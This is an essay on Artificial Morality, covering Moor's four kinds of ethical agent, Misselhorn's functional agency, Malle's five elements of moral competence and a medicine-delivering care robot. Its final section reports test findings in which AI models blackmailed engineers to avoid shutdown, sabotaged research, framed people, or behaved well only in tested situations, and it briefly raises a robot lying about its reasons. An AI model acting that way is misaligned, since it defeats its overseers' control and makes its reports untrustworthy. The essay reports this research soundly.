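# Artificial Morality: machines that function ethically and machines that society accepts

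## Artificial Morality and its two practical problems

Artificial Morality is the research field that deals with building machines able to make moral decisions. Its researchers study both robots and programs without a body. They hope to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that can recognise what is morally relevant in a situation and act on it. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, described the goal more modestly as designing artificial agents that act "as if they are moral agents". Engineers can start work on this goal before anyone has settled whether a machine can have a mind or free will. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) admitted that they disagreed about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind, but saw no reason for that to delay the work.

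Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, lists machine ethics, machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality as names for the field. Many authors use these names interchangeably, but some philosophers reserve "Artificial Morality" for the engineering and "machine ethics" for the philosophical questions it raises. On either usage, the field deals with the conduct of machines themselves, unlike computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers.

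Allen and colleagues argue that careful engineering may not be enough to make a machine safe. Hundreds of people, often at different companies, build the parts of a modern system, and there may be no one among them who fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. An autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but someone still gets hurt. They therefore argue that a machine working out of its designers' sight has to be able to foresee harm and choose among its options accordingly.

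Some of the earliest work used simulated games, as in the philosopher Peter Danielson's 1992 book, also called *Artificial Morality*. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson started the research programme called "machine ethics". In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalls that when they began, around the turn of the century, the prevailing view was that the idea belonged to science fiction. The Andersons therefore set themselves the limited task of showing that machines raise ethical questions long before they are fully autonomous, that a computer can represent ethics and calculate with it, and that ethical principles can guide a machine's behaviour.

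Their first paper appeared in 2004, and a symposium followed in 2005. According to Allen and colleagues, its contributions included a learning program that weighed duties in cases of informed consent, a way of mechanising the logic of obligation, and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out in 2009.

### The robot that brings medicine

The Andersons' own demonstration used Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how Nao can find a patient, bring over a medicine, talk, and e-mail an overseer, normally a doctor. The overseer first enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that could follow if the patient does not take it, and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest good expected from the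 medicine and how long it would take for that good to be lost.

The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating three duties: to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of a missed dose, and to respect the autonomy of a patient who is a competent adult. These levels change over time. Nao issues a reminder when reminding becomes preferable to staying silent under its ethical principle. It writes to the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. If the patient refused a vitamin pill, the levels would stay low and Nao would accept the refusal, but if the patient refused a heart drug, they would rise quickly and Nao would e-mail the doctor.

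Under the principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever leaving it unchallenged would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A learning program derived the principle from cases for which people had already given the ethically correct answer. The Andersons believed Nao was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle, but they noted that it could choose among only a few options.

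*Artificial Morality* (Kušić and Nurkić, 2019), a survey of the field by a psychologist and a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, uses a version of an example from Wallach and Allen in which a robot carrying medicine to an elderly person finds something in its way. The obstacle might be a child or, as the survey later adds, a religious object that the robot ought to avoid with care. The example is useful partly because it is unlike the life-and-death dilemmas that people usually associate with moral machines. Kušić and Nurkić think that small, frequent decisions matter more than the spectacular ones because there are so many of them. They cite a driver who wonders whether to break the speed limit to give a cyclist more room.

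What the robot should do depends partly on the ethical theory behind its program. A utilitarian robot chooses the action with the best total outcome for everyone affected, so if it were carrying an urgent medicine, it might squeeze past the child if waiting would endanger the patient more than squeezing past would endanger the child. A deontological robot respects duties or rights even when breaking them would produce a better total outcome. A rule against endangering bystanders would make it stop, and it would have to accept a competent adult's refusal to take the pill. The Andersons' robot follows neither theory in pure form, since each of its duties can give way to a stronger one.

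### Three problems, two of them practical

Kušić and Nurkić divide the field into a philosophical, a psychological and a technical problem. For them, the philosophical problem is whether machines can be moral agents, and they answer it with deliberately undemanding conditions taken from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. An agent must be the source of its own actions and act for reasons. If those reasons are moral, it is a moral agent.

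Kušić and Nurkić propose to judge whether a machine is the source of its own actions in the same way people judge one another. A waiter's friendliness tells us little about his character, because his job explains it. If he is rude, nothing in the situation explains it, so we conclude that he is a rude man. They argue that when nothing in a machine's situation noticeably explains what it does, we may likewise credit the machine with inner causes. The argument is appealing, but I think most philosophers would call it incomplete, because the waiter example shows how observers come to attribute a disposition and leaves open whether the disposition is there. A sceptic can also always point to the programmer as the outside cause.

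They phrase the psychological problem as "what is needed for machines to be perceived as moral?" As evidence that people might come to see machines this way, they cite a bargaining experiment in which participants treated robots as fairly as they treated humans. They advise designers to give machines more human-like traits and to make the machines' reasoning open to inspection. The technical problem is which principles to write into a machine, or which learning methods to use, so that it reaches correct ethical judgements in real conditions.

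Kušić and Nurkić combine the last two problems when they ask "how to make technically functional moral machines to also be socially functional agents". They do not formally define either kind of functionality, but the rest of the survey makes their meaning clear enough. Technical functionality is a machine's ability to reach morally right decisions in its area of use and carry them out. Social functionality is whether people treat the machine as a moral agent, let it make decisions and rely on it. Both are practical problems that engineers and psychologists can make progress on while philosophers continue to debate agency.

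This wording is particular to Kušić and Nurkić's survey. They write in a footnote, and repeat in their conclusion, that the existing literature contains no such classification, and they call theirs "a synthesis of our own examination of the field". Wallach and Allen had come close in their book *Moral Machines*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the three questions they used to frame it: whether the world needs artificial moral agents, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design such agents. The second question is close to the psychological problem, and the third is the technical one. The reviewer notes that most of the book is about design.

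### Why acceptance is a further problem

Kušić and Nurkić treat acceptance separately because people may distrust a machine that decides well and therefore not use it. They point out that public opinion about a technology's safety helps determine whether anyone can use it. They also hold that public opinion of intelligent machines is more negative than positive, but their support for this is weak, because they cite a philosophical handbook chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than a survey of the public.

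Allen and colleagues report that the London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964, and that engineers considered them safer than trains with human drivers. Rail workers feared for their jobs, passengers doubted the safety claims, and London Transport still had human drivers take trains through the stations. Planners in Paris later said that the only problems with such trains were "political, not technical". More than four decades after the first test, computers were driving Central Line trains through stations, with a human driver still in the cab.

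The trains show that the public can distrust a machine long after it performs well. They are weaker evidence about *moral* machines, since these trains make no ethical judgements and some of the resistance was about employment. Allen and colleagues expected a good safety record to overcome part of the distrust. They were sure, however, that most passengers would still believe that no program is adequate for some emergencies, and would prefer a human to make the decisions in those cases, some of them ethical.

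The Andersons see the relation between ethics and acceptance differently. In Scientific American they warn that people who suspect robots of being capable of unethical behaviour could reject autonomous robots altogether, and they propose ethical principles as the remedy. They also think people will be more comfortable with a robot that can cite its principle when asked for a justification. By 2021 they had extended the warning to systems built with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Anderson and colleagues report them as saying that such systems are unlikely to be acceptable without a guarantee of ethical behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), who critically examine the case for artificial moral agents, list a similar argument, "the necessity for public trust", among the reasons people often give for building them.

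If the Andersons are right, solving the technical problem would largely solve the social one. Kušić and Nurkić doubt this. They argue that even if a machine has working algorithms for helping others, people will still see it as something that cannot feel guilt over a mistake or compassion for someone in pain. This perceived coldness adds to distrust, however good the machine's decisions are. The Andersons' own wording is compatible with this doubt. They write that for robots to be welcome, their actions should be "perceived as fair, correct or simply kind", and making a machine seem fair can require different design choices from making it fair.

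### What success would mean for the medicine robot

The robot carrying the medicine succeeds technically if it keeps the child safe, still delivers the pills in time, distinguishes a refusal it should respect from one it should report, and moves carefully around the religious object. An ethicist could check most of this from a record of the robot's actions, without asking residents how they feel about it. The robot's conduct around the religious object is harder to judge, because that requires knowing what the household holds sacred.

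Social success depends on how the people around the robot act. The resident lets it in, takes the pills from it, tolerates its reminders and accepts that it may write to the doctor. Parents allow it in a corridor where their children play. Nurses leave the round to it and do other work. When the robot makes a mistake, people respond as they would to someone who has broken a rule, rather than only reporting a fault.

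A machine can function ethically without being accepted, or the reverse. A robot with sound judgement about missed doses can't protect a resident who finds it unsettling and shuts the door on it. Everyone might like a charming robot that never alerts the doctor, at least until a patient falls ill.

In 2019 the worry was mostly that people would not accept good machines. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made it just as pressing that people may accept machines that are not good. *Black Box Deployed* applies the old question of criteria for artificial moral agents to these models, and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) tests them as "artificial moral assistants", meaning systems that help people with moral questions. According to the latter paper, people already project moral expertise onto the models and increasingly go to them for moral advice. Some studies have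 found that people rate the models' moral answers as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. Yet researchers commonly test the models by asking which action is right in a given scenario, which reveals little about the reasoning behind the answer. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* aims to examine that reasoning directly.

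## What it means for a machine to function ethically

A chatbot that gives right moral answers without sound reasoning may or may not function ethically, depending on the definition. Under the loosest definition, a machine functions ethically if its effects on people are good, while the strictest requires consciousness and free will, which no engineer knows how to build.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

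In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor classifies the possibilities between these extremes. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robotic jockeys in Qatar that reduced the demand for children to ride racing camels.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually safety or security. For example, aircraft have devices that warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close, and cash machines check the balance before paying out the right amount. Moor describes this as a kind of built-in virtue. A machine can also have built-in vices, like a computer that a virus has programmed to send spam. In all these cases, people did the moral thinking and the machine only responds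 automatically.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. Moor says such a machine acts *from* ethics, not merely in accordance with it. The Andersons' robot, which weighs three duties against one another, is a small step toward this. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things in the world). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

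Moor wants the field to aim for explicit agents, because full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. He defends this goal by comparing explicit agents to chess programs, which play well without consciousness or free will because they receive the necessary information and process it properly. People may need free will to resist temptation, but engineers could build a robot that has no temptations. The comparison with chess is a little too neat, because chess has rules that determine who has won, while nothing comparable determines whether a robot was right to report a patient's refusal. Moor replies that people also manage without an algorithm for ethics, and that a robot could use some equivalent of whatever procedure they use. He thought the most serious obstacle was computers' lack of common sense, though large language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

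The boundaries between the kinds are less firm than the names suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. This is hard to dispute for the watch and the cash machine, since whatever is morally good about them comes from the people who design and use them, but it is much more contentious for explicit agents. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

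### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen describe machines on two sliding scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how much a machine can do without an operator, and ethical sensitivity is how well it can detect and use morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither. Yale Scientific gives the thermostat as an example of a device with a little sensitivity and autonomy, because it senses the temperature and can turn on the furnace. Its sensitivity is hardly ethical, though.

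Machines low on these scales have what Wallach and Allen call operational morality. Wallach explains that the designers of a simple system with a limited job may be able to foresee every option and program a suitable response to each. As autonomy and sensitivity grow, the machine faces more situations than anyone can plan for. It then needs functional morality, the capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them itself. Wallach adds in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that the machine need not imitate human moral reasoning, as long as it has some explicit method of evaluating its possible actions.

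The two scales are independent, as four devices show:

| Device | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Kind of morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety lock | None | Some, all of it due to the designers | Operational |
| Autopilot | High | Little or none | Functional |
| MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics | Little or none | High | Functional |
| Vacuum robot that spares ladybirds | Moderate | Narrow | On the border |

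The autopilot and MedEthEx both count as functionally moral in Wallach and Allen's sense. The autopilot flies a plane while taking almost no moral considerations into account, and MedEthEx deals with dilemmas about patients but can do nothing for a patient. A machine can therefore be functionally moral without being a moral agent. A robot on a medicine round would need some of MedEthEx's judgement and some of the autopilot's independence.

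An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner runs over ladybirds without detecting them. Developers have tried giving a prototype an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. If the module just stops the wheels whenever the camera detects a red shell with black spots, the robot has a reflex like the aircraft alarm, and the designers decided that ladybirds matter. If the robot can also work out what to do about a spider, or about a ladybird in a corner its owner wants clean, it has begun to assess the situation for itself.

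Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), define ethical decision making as the selection of actions where constraints, principles, values and social norms play a central part in determining what is acceptable. They include quick, habitual responses as well as deliberate ones, so a robot's instant swerve around a child can be an ethical decision, provided some value helped to produce it.

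These accounts allow a more exact definition of technical functionality. A machine has it in a given area of use if it registers the morally relevant features of the situations that arise there, bases its choice on them, and reliably carries out a choice that is right or at least defensible. The restriction to an area of use matters. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will ever be fully competent in moral matters, but thinks they could still work in limited areas of public morality that demand less moral sensitivity. A resident's bedroom is probably not such an area, so the medicine robot is a harder project than its simple errand suggests.

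### Moral reasons without responsibility

Philosophers usually require a moral agent to act for a reason, not just to make choices that depend on the right features. On the standard account, which goes back to David Hume, a reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has a copy. A moral reason combines a belief with a moral attitude instead of an ordinary desire. The medicine robot would need something like the attitude that patients ought not to come to harm and something like the belief that this patient has missed a heart drug.

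Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a machine can have either. Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do, a condition that is easy to meet. John Searle sets a much stricter one. He imagines sitting in a room and following a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

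Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, looks for a position between these two. She calls a machine a moral agent in a functional sense if its actions result from processing moral information. Its internal states, which she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, function like beliefs and desires. The prefix comes from Kendall Walton's term for the pity readers feel for Anna Karenina, which feels like pity although they know that she never existed. Machines, by contrast, feel nothing, and what their states are about derives from programmers and users. If the medicine robot has stored the fact that the patient missed the eight o'clock dose, and this entry together with the robot's weighting of harm causes it to e-mail the doctor, the entry functions as a belief would.

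Sceptics object that the programmers make the decisions. Misselhorn answers that a chess program plays far better than its programmers, who cannot predict or control its moves in a given game. She grants that the software still determines each move, but argues that humans in a deterministic world would be in the same position and would still be agents. A roulette wheel is unpredictable too but is not an agent, so her case also depends on the machine's behaviour being directed at a goal and suited to reaching it.

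She nevertheless denies that such a machine is responsible for what it does, because responsibility requires consciousness, free will and genuine intentionality, and quasi-beliefs provide none of these. In her words, "agency without responsibility is the central mark of AI systems." *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* gives the related reason that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Moor is content to hold a robot causally responsible and repair it.

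In *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn* (DWIH New York), Misselhorn compares functional morality to the conventional stage in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, because the machine's standards come from its programming rather than its own deliberation. The machine's status as a moral agent also depends on people. Misselhorn imagines a chatbot that recognises mental crises and offers help. If it kept running after humanity had died out, it would no longer be a moral agent, since nobody would be left to interpret its output, whereas the last surviving human would still be one.

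Critics may feel that "deciding" means very little without responsibility. Small children are a partial counterexample. A toddler can comfort a crying friend because the friend is sad, long before anyone holds the toddler fully responsible. But adults can answer for a toddler, and it is less clear who answers for the robot. If it fails to report a refusal and the patient dies, it may be that no one intended the failure or could have foreseen or stopped it. A more capable machine would fail this way less often, but that would not make anyone responsible for the remaining failures.

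### Malle's five elements

Kušić and Nurkić report that the psychologist Bertram Malle proposes identifying the abilities that make people morally competent and using them to guide design, instead of looking for a definition of moral agency. A machine can then be morally competent to different degrees.

Malle lists five elements of moral competence: a moral vocabulary, norms, moral judgement and the feelings that go with it, decision and action, and communication. Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave* (2019), treat vocabulary and norms as the constituents of moral competence, and judgement, action and communication as activities. They thought robots at the time had rudimentary competence at best. Schmiljun (2017), in *Robot Morality*, objects to every item on Malle's list.

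All the activities depend on norms. The medicine robot needs norms about punctual doses, children in corridors, refusals and whatever the household holds sacred, and it needs a way to determine when one norm overrides another. Malle sees norms as the rules by which a community regulates itself, and he compares them to the goals robots already have, such as where to go and what to carry. Schmiljun objects that scientists do not yet know how the human mind represents norms. This objection matters less if, as Wallach holds, machines need not reason as people do. Schmiljun also asks whether designers should install all the world's norms or proceed country by country, which is harder to answer. Malle and Scheutz agree that nobody can program the whole network of norms in advance, and they want robots to learn the norms of the place where the robots work.

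Moral vocabulary includes words for norms ("fair", "prohibited"), for violations ("reckless", "intentional") and for responses to violations ("excuse", "forgiveness"). The robot needs it to understand a resident who says that she skipped the pill on purpose and that the nurse is not to blame. Binary code would be of little use to her, though Schmiljun asks why a machine should need human words when binary code is more precise. He also asks, more persuasively, how designers can ensure that a robot uses moral words as people do when culture and history influence those words so strongly. Today's language models use such words fluently, but a model may still use "respect" in a different sense from the person it is talking to.

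Malle divides moral cognition into judgements about events and judgements about agents. To judge an event, a robot only has to detect that something has violated a norm, for example that the eight o'clock dose is still in the dispenser at nine. To judge an agent, it has to know who caused the event, whether they meant to, and what they were thinking. Schmiljun thinks even events are difficult to judge, because a robot that sees a police officer kill a terrorist must recognise that the killing may have been necessary. The medicine robot faces a milder version of this problem if the doctor cancelled the drug that morning. Schmiljun also faults Malle for giving emotion too small a role, citing Daniel Kahneman's work on how intuitive and emotional most human judgement is. This objection matters more for a robot meant to judge as people do than for one that only has to judge correctly. Moor suggests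 that a robot could infer people's needs and emotions from their behaviour without having emotions itself.

Moral decision and action may require a robot to reconcile its own goals with shared norms, for instance when its battery runs low just as a resident's heart drug is due. Schmiljun accuses Malle of contradicting himself by saying that robots can act reasonably while doubting that they can pursue both their own goals and a community's values. He points out that robots already coordinate their battery levels, routes and duties. This is evidence that robots can cooperate with one another, but coordinating routes does not require them to judge how much a resident's health matters.

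Moral communication would let a robot explain why it is writing to the doctor or apologise for bringing the pills late, and would let people blame the robot. Schmiljun agrees with Malle that robots able to learn and make their own decisions can be appropriate targets of blame. For Malle, blame informs and corrects whoever receives it, so it can work on anything that learns. Misselhorn's view seems to contradict this because it concerns a different question, whether the machine *deserves* blame. Schmiljun has doubts about the robot's explanations, because a robot might not have access to the reasons on which it acted, and might hide them and lie if it put some higher norm above honesty.

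Schmiljun also argues that a robot with all five elements would have so many features of a person that we would have to accept it as one, and he says Malle leaves open what rights it would have. It does not clearly follow that such a robot would be a person, because Schmiljun himself cites Harry Frankfurt's view that a person can identify with their own desires and reflect on them, and none of the five elements requires that. He reads Malle as requiring the complete set for moral competence, but Malle has also written of robots with one or more of the elements. On that looser reading, engineers can use the list to find out what a particular robot lacks without settling who counts as a person.

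### Right by accident

Misselhorn requires an explicit moral agent to recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation *as such* and respond because of them. If the medicine robot stops in front of a child only because its battery has just died, it clearly fails this test, even though the child is safe and the robot stopped exactly where it should. Immanuel Kant's example of a merchant who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business also falls short, since the merchant does what duty requires only as long as it pays. An explicit moral agent need not, however, act out of duty, as Kant's ideal person does.

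A machine that is right by coincidence may go wrong as soon as its circumstances change, without any warning in its past record. Moor imagines a program, named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. The program had good effects until 2000 and bad ones afterwards, although nothing in it had changed. From 2000 on, it mistook new dates for old ones.

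A robot with a bumper that makes it stop for every obstacle keeps a child safe by design, because its designers knew that children would be around. This makes it an implicit ethical agent. But it will also stop and wait behind a dropped newspaper, even when a heart drug is overdue. It is technically functional only in places where stopping is always right.

Watching one delivery is not enough to tell these robots apart. Moor would ask a robot to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about ethics for their verdicts to be a reliable standard. But a robot could give a persuasive justification unrelated to why it acted. Varying the situation would also help, for instance by replacing the child with a cardboard box and checking whether the robot still waits.

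### Safe, but against a person's wishes

Suppose a robot holds a resident's bedroom door shut until she has swallowed her vitamin pill. Nobody is injured and she never misses a dose, so it works perfectly as a safety device. It still acts wrongly, because she is a competent adult and it gives no weight to her refusal.

Wallach describes moral sensitivity as an extension of the engineer's concern with safety, and many designers may come to it that way. But safety is only one of the values at stake in care, and it can conflict with privacy and autonomy. Moor notices the same problem in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to let a human come to harm through inaction. Most plans involve some risk, so a robot that strictly followed the law would constantly interfere with people's plans. A safety feature can even put someone in danger. A car that won't start when it detects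 alcohol on the driver's breath prevents accidents, but it could also stop a woman who has been drinking from escaping a violent partner.

Always obeying the resident is no solution either, since a confused patient may refuse a drug that keeps him alive. People also differ in how they weigh their health against their privacy. In her interview with DWIH New York, Misselhorn hopes for a care system that adapts to each user's weighting. Such a system might let one resident skip a vitamin pill but keep reminding another who had asked it to. For self-driving cars she wants generally binding rules, because the cars also affect pedestrians and children who have no chance to consent.

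Even a robot that weighs all of this correctly may not be entitled to make the decision. Moor imagines a robot competent to choose a woman's next meal, and thinks she would still be justified in wanting to choose for herself. He sees a better case for letting machines decide where people are too biased or incompetent to do so fairly. His example is the distribution of aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the robots would at some point have to decide whom to help first.

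## How ethical function is built and tested

Someone would have to give Moor's robots a standard for deciding whom to help first after a disaster. Engineers can write moral principles into a machine (the top-down method) or let it learn from cases (the bottom-up method). A hybrid machine starts with some values and learns the rest.

### From principle to case

Top-down construction starts with a principle, such as utilitarianism, which engineers then have to express in quantities a program can calculate with. When the medicine robot finds a child in its way, the program lists what the robot could do (wait, squeeze past, turn back). For each action, it estimates how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be for everyone affected, then picks the action with the least total expected harm.

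Suppose the engineers count each minute of delay as 1 unit of harm and knocking the child over as 500. If squeezing past has a 1% chance of knocking the child over, its expected harm is 5 units. Waiting three minutes for the child to move does only 3 units of harm, so the robot waits. If the drug were so urgent that each minute of delay counted as 10 units, waiting would do 30 units of harm and the robot would squeeze past.

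The arithmetic is trivial, but deciding where the numbers should come from is hard. A utilitarian has to compare the patient's harm with the child's, and the theory provides no common scale. It also sets no limit on how far ahead the program should look. Kušić and Nurkić doubt that such a program could ever collect and compare all the information it needs.

A deontological program would check actions against rules instead of adding up harms. Its engineers have to rank the rules so that they don't contradict one another. Under Kant's theory, the program would also need to know people's intentions and motives, which a robot can't easily observe. Some systems of rules are also undecidable, meaning no procedure can determine what follows from them in every possible case.

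Both kinds of program have trouble getting from a general principle to a particular case. A rule about respecting a household's religion won't help a robot that can't tell a sacred wooden figure from a toy. Philosophers treat this as part of the frame problem. Any new fact might matter, so a program needs a way to ignore nearly all of them without missing the one that does. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons conclude that no set of exceptionless principles can capture all of morality, but they allow that principles can capture part of it, which may be enough for a robot with one job.

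### Learning from cases

In the simplest bottom-up method, engineers collect situations and the judgements people consider correct for them. A learning program adjusts its internal settings until its own judgements match, and the engineers then test it on new cases. Kušić and Nurkić list other versions, in which a machine learns by trial and error, goes through something like a childhood, or develops through simulated evolution. Because nobody has to state a principle, the bottom-up approach suits moral particularists, philosophers who think moral skill consists in noticing what matters in a situation rather than applying strict principles.

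The main difficulty is that engineers can't easily tell what the machine has learned. For example, a robot might be trained on a year of nurses' rounds in a care home where the doctor was away at weekends. If the nurses seldom reported refusals of medication on Saturdays, the robot might learn that refusals don't matter on Saturdays. Its behaviour would closely match the nurses' records, so the mistake might go unnoticed until a resident refused a heart drug on a Saturday and the robot didn't report it.

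Kušić and Nurkić also worried about bad data and about how long such a machine would take to develop. Misselhorn thought bottom-up systems were too hard to predict and explain for practical use. She wanted developers to confine them to strictly controlled laboratory conditions.

### Choosing the starting values

The designers of a hybrid machine choose values suited to its area of use, and the machine learns from experience how to apply them. Kušić and Nurkić compare such a machine to a child who must follow its parents' rules but also finds things out for itself. The Andersons' work on Nao was a modest example, since they specified the duties and a program learned from cases how to balance them.

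The designers still have to decide which values to start with. Kušić and Nurkić suggest the five "moral foundations" that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues consider universal: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Designers would adjust the weight of each foundation to suit the culture in which the machine will work, so a robot for religious households would give more weight to sanctity.

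Kušić and Nurkić note that these differences are greater within cultures than between them, so a robot built for a country's average household would suit many households there badly. The theory also describes what people value, and a community can value the wrong things, for instance by giving authority too much weight. Kušić and Nurkić include loyalty partly because it would serve as "an acceptance tool". Loyalty may make a machine popular with its owner, but that is no reason to expect the machine to act well.

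In 2019 they considered hybrids the most promising method, but "out of the current theoretical and technical reach". They thought existing accounts of how people acquire moral competence did not fit the way neural networks learn.

### Language models and written principles

Developers built language models without waiting for a better theory. A model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, including much moral argument and advice. This is bottom-up learning, although nobody has marked the judgements in it as correct or incorrect. The developer then trains the model further on example conversations and rewards it for good responses.

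According to the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, earlier models did so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed unattainable. Instruction-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed this. Companies soon deployed such models widely, with nothing like the confinement Misselhorn had recommended.

Some developers also train their models on written principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and they describe the document as crucial to Claude's training. It includes a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains considerations for Claude to weigh.

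The result is a kind of hybrid, but most of the learning comes before the principles, the reverse of the order Kušić and Nurkić imagined. The principles are written in ordinary English. Engineers don't have to turn "respect" into a number, because the model has already learned from human writing how people use the word. They do have to find out whether training a model on the principles makes it act on them.

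In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed engineers to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic mostly blame gaps in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenarios the model had tools and could act on its own. They think it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, much of it science fiction, about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test of sabotage, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

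Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an AI has a strong goal and could reach it unethically but does not. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction encouraging the model to reflect on its values, and deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it more often gave ethical reasons for its actions. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set.

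Another kind of training used conversations much less like the tests. A user asks for advice about a dilemma, and the AI, which has no decision of its own to make, gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude finally rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%.

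Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations.

These experiments are good evidence that teaching a model reasons can improve its conduct. It is less clear whether the model then acts *for* those reasons. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a model gives its user, and they admit that they do not fully understand why their methods work. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

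Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give another reason to teach principles as well as examples. Before the usual training on examples, they trained models on documents discussing a written set of principles. Models later trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents discussed. The examples evidently fit more than one set of values, much as the nurses' records fit more than one rule about refusals.

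Lindsey (2026), also from Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

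The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's smaller models and looked for kinds of training that carry over to new situations. They also found training that carried over badly. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A good score can therefore mean that a model has learned little more than how to behave in the test.

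### Right answers and right reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on language models' ethics and found that researchers focus mainly on whether the models' verdicts match human judgements about carefully prepared cases. Verdicts matter, since a model that recommends ignoring a missed dose of a heart drug has failed however well it argues. But a correct verdict on a familiar case is weak evidence of competence, because the model's training data may have included the case and the standard answer.

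In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a programme of better tests in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of co-author Joshua May's university, the programme is based on a distinction between moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral *competence*, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is close to what Misselhorn requires of an explicit moral agent.

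One obstacle to testing is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the possibility that a model only imitates moral reasoning. They recommend asking questions that models are unlikely to have seen before, such as an odd case of artificial insemination that scrambles the usual family relationships. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

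*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral reasoning of six language models, not just their verdicts, with that of non-experts and professional philosophers. It scored their answers on identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information was missing.

On standard cases the models generally did better than the non-experts. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new cases with the relevant features hidden among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than the humans. Part of moral judgment is deciding which details matter, and the writer of a standard case has already done this by leaving out the rest. The medicine robot in a corridor would have to do it itself. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better,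 but standard cases still don't test this skill.

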